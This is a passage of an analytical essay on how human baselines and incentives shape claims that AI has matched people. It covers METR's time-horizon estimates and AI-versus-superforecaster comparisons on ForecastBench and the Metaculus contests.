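One clear advantage of fixed thresholds is that they don't depend on how hard contractors tried to finish. An error in the human success rate can change a human-relative estimate from 36 minutes to 444 billion minutes, but it doesn't affect the 50% horizon. The author accepts that both measures have weaknesses and suggests reporting them together. Of the human-relative versions, the one with a moderately stronger baseline seems the most useful, because its slope differs enough from the AI slopes to keep the formula stable.

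### The dates against METR's 2026 measurements

METR has since revised the data behind the post's projections. Its January 2026 update, which included more tasks, raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%, and cut the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%. The March correction then lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Refitting the hyperbola to the revised data would give different dates.

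METR's February results for Claude Opus 4.6 are detailed enough to calculate human-relative horizons. The model's 50% horizon of 12 hours and 80% horizon of about 70 minutes imply a slope of 0.41. The last column below uses METR's rough correction for noise in the task lengths, which steepens the slope to about 0.53.

| Human success on 16-hour tasks | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, corrected for noise |
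|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 440 minutes | 444 billion minutes | About 16 trillion minutes | About 20,000 minutes |
| 50% | 39 minutes | 36 minutes | About 7.5 hours | About 4 hours |
| 80% | 14 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 minutes | 38 minutes |

The Opus 4.6 figures combine a human curve from METR's original tasks with an AI curve from the larger set, so they are only a rough guide. Still, correcting for noise divides the horizon by about 800 million with the measured baseline, but by about two with the 50% baseline.

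Against the measured baseline, AI was ahead on 16-hour tasks well before the post's first date, 2 September 2026. Opus 4.6's curve puts its success rate on such tasks at about 46%, or 36% after the noise correction, compared with 22% for the contractors. Nobody can check whether AI was ahead at every length by September, because METR had no tasks long enough and no human results to compare with.

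Compared with the stronger baselines, Opus 4.6 was slightly behind the 50% one on 16-hour tasks and far behind the 80% one, even without the noise correction. With a shared slope, METR's estimates put its 50% horizon at about 8.4 hours. If that horizon doubles every 131 days, AI reaches the 50% baseline on 16-hour tasks around June 2026 and the 80% baseline around April 2027. The April 2027 date happens to match the post's, but it covers only tasks up to 16 hours. With a seven-month doubling time, it moves to January 2028.

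According to Newsroom America, METR reported in its November update that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that its staff did not think any of the evaluations AI models had designed for them were useful. Progress on tasks that a program can score may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will overtake people at work that requires judgment.

The measured human curve is also low compared with results from real work. It puts human success at about 42% on a three-hour task and 33% on a six-hour one, slightly below the 46% and 35% that OpenAI estimated for its agents on research tasks of similar length. The tasks are different, so this doesn't show that the agents had reached human level. But few research teams would keep an employee who failed more than half of their three-hour tasks, and OpenAI says people remain central to its research. The agents' success also varied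 widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that runs finished models.

According to the measured curve, the best models had been ahead of METR's contractors for most of the year, but none of the models Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

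## Forecasting contests: projected parity and the humans it was measured against

Crossover dates based on METR's contractors need many assumptions because METR did not set out to measure how often people succeed. Forecasting is a better test case. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited people specifically to compare them with AI. In October 2025 it projected when AI would predict events as accurately as the best human forecasters, and by July 2026 it had results to compare with that projection.

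### ForecastBench and the people behind its baseline

*Superforecasters* are people who have repeatedly done well in forecasting tournaments, mainly on geopolitical questions. According to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study found that they could predict which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

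On the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, people and AI systems estimate the probability of events that have not happened yet, so no system can have seen the answers in training. "Market questions" come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. The institute generates "dataset questions" from regularly updated data, such as whether riots in the Philippines will become more frequent. A forecaster's overall score is the average of their Brier scores (lower is better) on the two types. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

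In July 2024, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, collected forecasts from two groups of people on 200 questions.

| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 500 | 39 |
| Time | One hour for 20 questions | Nine days, starting with 20 questions each |
| Pay | $5 plus an accuracy bonus for an introductory survey, then a flat $10 for the main one | $1,000 guaranteed, plus bonuses for individual accuracy |
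| Average forecasts per question | 49 | 8 |
| Brier score of the median forecast | 0.121 | 0.096 |

The best AI model scored 0.122, almost level with the public. On market questions, its prompt included the current market price, which the public also saw. Without those prices, no model did better than 0.136.

The public's score is probably a weak baseline. Participants earned nothing extra for careful work on the main survey and had little time for it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, counts 90 market questions among the 200. The other 110 each asked for a probability on eight future dates. A typical participant therefore had to give about 97 probabilities in an hour, or one every 37 seconds, and also write down their reasons. Taking the median of 49 answers limits the effect of a few careless participants, but it can't correct for time pressure on everyone.

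Superforecasters had far more time and better reasons to try, although the budget was small by commercial standards. Their guaranteed pay totaled $39,000, or $195 per question. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from superforecasters can cost a client more than $10,000 and take a week. That price also covers the seller's other costs and profit, but the forecasters probably spend more time per question for a client than they did for ForecastBench.

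### A projected date of November 2026

Karger and colleagues first projected the amount of training computing power, rather than the date, at which AI models would match superforecasters. They fitted a line to the models' scores and training computing power, and it reached the superforecasters' score at about 6.5 × 10^26 operations. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval was almost 900 times the lower end. If the superforecasters' score had been 0.01 better, the line would have reached it at 2.3 times as much computing power.

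A year later, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, projected that the best models would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. These scores are not comparable with those from 2024, because the institute had started adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. The projection assumed that the best models' scores would keep falling by about 0.016 a year.

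GPT-4.5 was ahead of that line. At 0.016 a year, its gap of 0.020 would close in May 2026, 15 months after its release in February 2025.

Bastani and colleagues also projected parity in June 2026 for dataset questions and March 2026 for market questions. Both dates are earlier than the overall one, probably because different models led on the two types, while overall parity requires a single model that is good at both.

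On this straight trend, a human score better by 0.01 would delay parity by 0.01 ÷ 0.016 = 0.625 years, or 7.5 months.

| Superforecasters' score | Delay | Projected parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.081 (measured) | None | November 2026 |
| 0.076 | 4 months | March 2027 |
| 0.071 | 7.5 months | Mid-2027 |
| 0.061 | 15 months | February 2028 |

A difference of 0.01 is substantial among good forecasters. Someone who gives an 80% chance to events that happen 90% of the time scores 0.10 on them, and someone who correctly gives 90% scores 0.09. The superforecasters beat the public by 0.025 in 2024, though the public worked under poor conditions. Higher pay alone would probably not have gained the superforecasters another 0.01, but more research time and closer teamwork might have.

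Even then, the new date would have stayed well within the original confidence interval, which extends 14 months past November 2026. The delay also depends on how fast scores improve. Among models that answered market questions without seeing the prices, scores improved by 0.036 a year, and at that rate an extra 0.01 takes just over three months.

### Parity in July 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least that large 41% of the time. Two xAI systems had p-values of 0.15 and 0.16, and a Google DeepMind system had a p-value of 0.14.

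These tests did not detect a difference, which doesn't show that none exists. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind could easily be a little worse than superforecasters. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead and may shift as more questions resolve.

The announcement came four months before the projected date, but it doesn't show that the trend sped up. The models behind the projection had simple prompts and no access to news, and Bastani and colleagues had warned that these models would probably do better with more help. Cassi's system splits a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. By July 2026, the AI forecasters had much more help, while the human forecasts were still those from July 2024.

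Today's systems and the superforecasters have not answered any of the same questions, so the institute compares them indirectly. For market questions, it measures each forecaster against the market price on the day forecasts were due. For dataset questions, it estimates each question's difficulty from how other forecasters did on it, so that scores on different questions can be compared.

The human score in this comparison is based on few questions. By August 2026, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved, compared with 521 dataset forecasts. Each type makes up half of the overall score, so each resolved market question has about nine times the weight of a dataset forecast.

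Cassi's system was the first AI system the institute had named as ranking above the superforecasters on market questions. Dominus calculates that the system's Brier score was 0.0220 better than the market's, and the superforecasters' was 0.0173 better. If the superforecasters had scored 0.005 better, they would have kept the lead. Chance could easily have changed their score by that much, since the 95% confidence interval for their advantage over the market runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354.

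The published scores can also mislead. ForecastBench now converts Brier scores into an index on which higher is better. The superforecasters' index for market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. Dominus attributes the fall to the conversion, which depends on the average difficulty of all market questions, including new ones.

### Good Judgment's objections

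Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, nonprofits and companies, so it has a commercial interest in superforecasters staying ahead of AI. In *Not So Fast*, published about a week after the parity announcement, Good Judgment argues that the institute compared improving AI systems with a snapshot of human forecasters from 2024.

The institute itself lists the age of the human forecasts as its first caveat and says the statistical comparison becomes less reliable over time. Neither side can say how large the error is. Superforecasters may have improved since 2024, partly by using AI, but errors in the difficulty adjustment could favour either people or AI.

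Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. This criticism is only partly right, because Karger and colleagues let participants see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine days. The baseline is also the median of about eight people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's. Still, people who start out working separately and then have a few days of discussion collaborate less than an established team would.

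The complaint that superforecasters barely updated their forecasts is accurate, because ForecastBench scores one set of forecasts submitted by a fixed date. AI systems follow the same rule, so it doesn't obviously favour them. But it leaves out a skill that clients pay for, judging how much to revise a forecast after news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, markets swung towards the view that US interest rates would stop rising. According to Good Judgment, superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right. A company selling forecasts will naturally choose examples where it did well, but ForecastBench can't show whether this one is typical.

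Good Judgment objects that parity is hard to interpret when some market questions, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, depend heavily on records that a computer can look up. Its clients ask about new situations with little data, and it says AI has not matched superforecasters in that work, though Good Judgment has only a small sample.

### Whether AI copied the market

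GPT-4.5 did well on market questions mainly by repeating the prices in its prompt. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that the institute did not address this problem when it announced parity.

Copying the price was a good strategy for a weak forecaster. Dominus compared the institute's own test models with and without the prices. The models did little better without the prices than if they had answered 50% every time. Seeing the prices improved their forecasts greatly, but they still did slightly worse than if they had submitted the price itself.

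But copying market prices can't explain the result of the leading system, Cassi's. The prices in the prompts were ten days old by the time forecasts were due. Copying them would have scored about 0.008 worse than the up-to-date market, while Cassi's system scored 0.022 better. It may well have started from market prices, but it must have improved on them or been lucky. The superforecasters used market prices too. One wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right.

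Luck could explain the July result, because so many systems take part. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. In a February 2026 survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030. Some superforecasters had raised the concern about luck before July. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes one respondent's warning that, with enough attempts, some AI system would eventually pass the mark by chance.

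### Did the superforecasters try hard enough?

A larger bonus in 2024 would not have resolved any of Good Judgment's objections, because none of them is about motivation. Two concern the conditions of the test (teamwork and updating), two concern what the comparison means (the age of the forecasts and the choice of questions), and one concerns the AI side (copying).

The pay scheme still left some room for low effort. The guaranteed $1,000 was the same however long someone worked, so a person who spent 10 hours on the forecasts earned $100 an hour and one who spent 40 hours earned $25, before any bonus. But the accuracy bonuses gave people a reason to keep working, and superforecasters care about their track records.

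Researchers could check for low effort using data from Karger and colleagues, whose superforecasters recorded what they searched for and which web pages they found useful. If those who did more research were much more accurate on the same questions, the others might have improved by working harder, although the more diligent forecasters might have been more skilled to begin with.

### Professionals recruited each season

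The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of old human data by running new comparisons. It chooses ten "Pro Forecasters" for their accuracy on its site and their clear explanations. In spring 2026 they answered 99 questions that AI forecasting systems (bots) also answered. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

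Metaculus then combined the Pros' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten bots, which it chose by their results on other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is:

score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

Both probabilities are those the teams gave to the actual outcome. A negative score means the Pros did better. The last column below converts each average score into an example in which the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%.

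| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability if the Pros gave 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 71% |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 73% |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 67% |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 79.8% |

A straight line through the first four results would have projected the bots falling 3.5 points further behind each quarter and never catching up. The results were noisy enough that the true gap might have been constant over that year. By the next comparison with Pros, in early 2026, the gap had almost disappeared.

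In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass its Pros in mid-2027. That projection was based on individual AI models with a standard prompt, whereas the bot team consisted of ten of the best systems developers could build. As with ForecastBench, the date when AI appeared to reach human level depended heavily on how much help it received.

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap of 0.26 points, which gives no sign of a real difference between the teams. But a test of this size would miss a modest difference. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran 3.6 points either side of the average. If better incentives had improved the Pros' performance by 2 points that season, the bots would have scored −3.25, and Metaculus would still have found no significant difference.

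The best people remained ahead of the best individual bots. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in summer, down from nine in spring. The spring ranking used total points, which penalised bots that missed questions. One bot averaged a higher score than six of the Pros but ranked 15th because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. The bots' team result also depended on choosing good members, since a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

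Pay is the main gap in what we know about the Pros. In its account of the spring tournament, Metaculus says bot makers competed for $50,000 but doesn't say what the Pros earned. The Pros have a reason besides pay to do well, since Metaculus offers their forecasts to paying clients and a good record could bring them work. But readers can't tell whether spending an extra hour on a difficult question was worthwhile for them.

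### An open contest with a $5,000 pool

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the human entrants shared $5,000 in proportion to their points. A season has about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. If 50 committed people split the money equally, each would get $100, or $2 per question, for forecasts they had to keep up to date for months.

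Metaculus found that only 54 of the 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. One of Metaculus's own bots ranked 33rd, which put it in the top 3% of all entrants but in the bottom half of those 54. The average entrant is a very weak baseline because most entrants skipped much of the contest.

The AI winners also had to beat the committed entrants, so low participation doesn't explain their victory. But the prize may be too small to attract the best forecasters, because someone who can predict better than the market can earn more by betting. One developer of an AI forecasting system reportedly turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on a prediction market. Hindustan Times notes that the Cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and Astral Codex Ten adds that luck plays a large part in any such contest. Humans had taken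 the top two places the season before.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author has worked with an AI forecasting company, compares the Cup's results to exhibition matches. The two Metaculus contests, held over the same summer, fit that description. In one, AI came first against volunteers sharing $5,000. In the other, four of ten selected professionals beat every bot they faced. The contests used different questions and scoring, so the people's motivation and skill can't explain the whole difference in results.

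### Replacing the 2024 forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment argues that repeating the old design would only produce another baseline that goes out of date. It prefers an ongoing contest with regular updates, varied question formats and time horizons, and topics nominated by decision-makers.

A new round would remove much of the uncertainty caused by comparing people and AI on different questions, but firm results would take time. Some dataset questions resolve within a week, but more than a third of the market questions from 2024 were still open two years later. Until those resolve, the institute scores forecasts against the current market price.

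Skilled forecasters now often use AI for research, so a new sample may also be a different kind of baseline. It could show what people can do with AI's help, while the 2024 sample is probably closer to what they can do alone. The institute could measure both by randomly assigning some superforecasters to work without AI, if enough agreed.

AI probably still trails the best human forecasters on some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, written after conversations with people at the institute, says AI now equals or beats the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. But the experts thought it was still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. They were preparing an experiment to measure this. The pay and working conditions of its human forecasters could affect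 when AI appears to overtake them.
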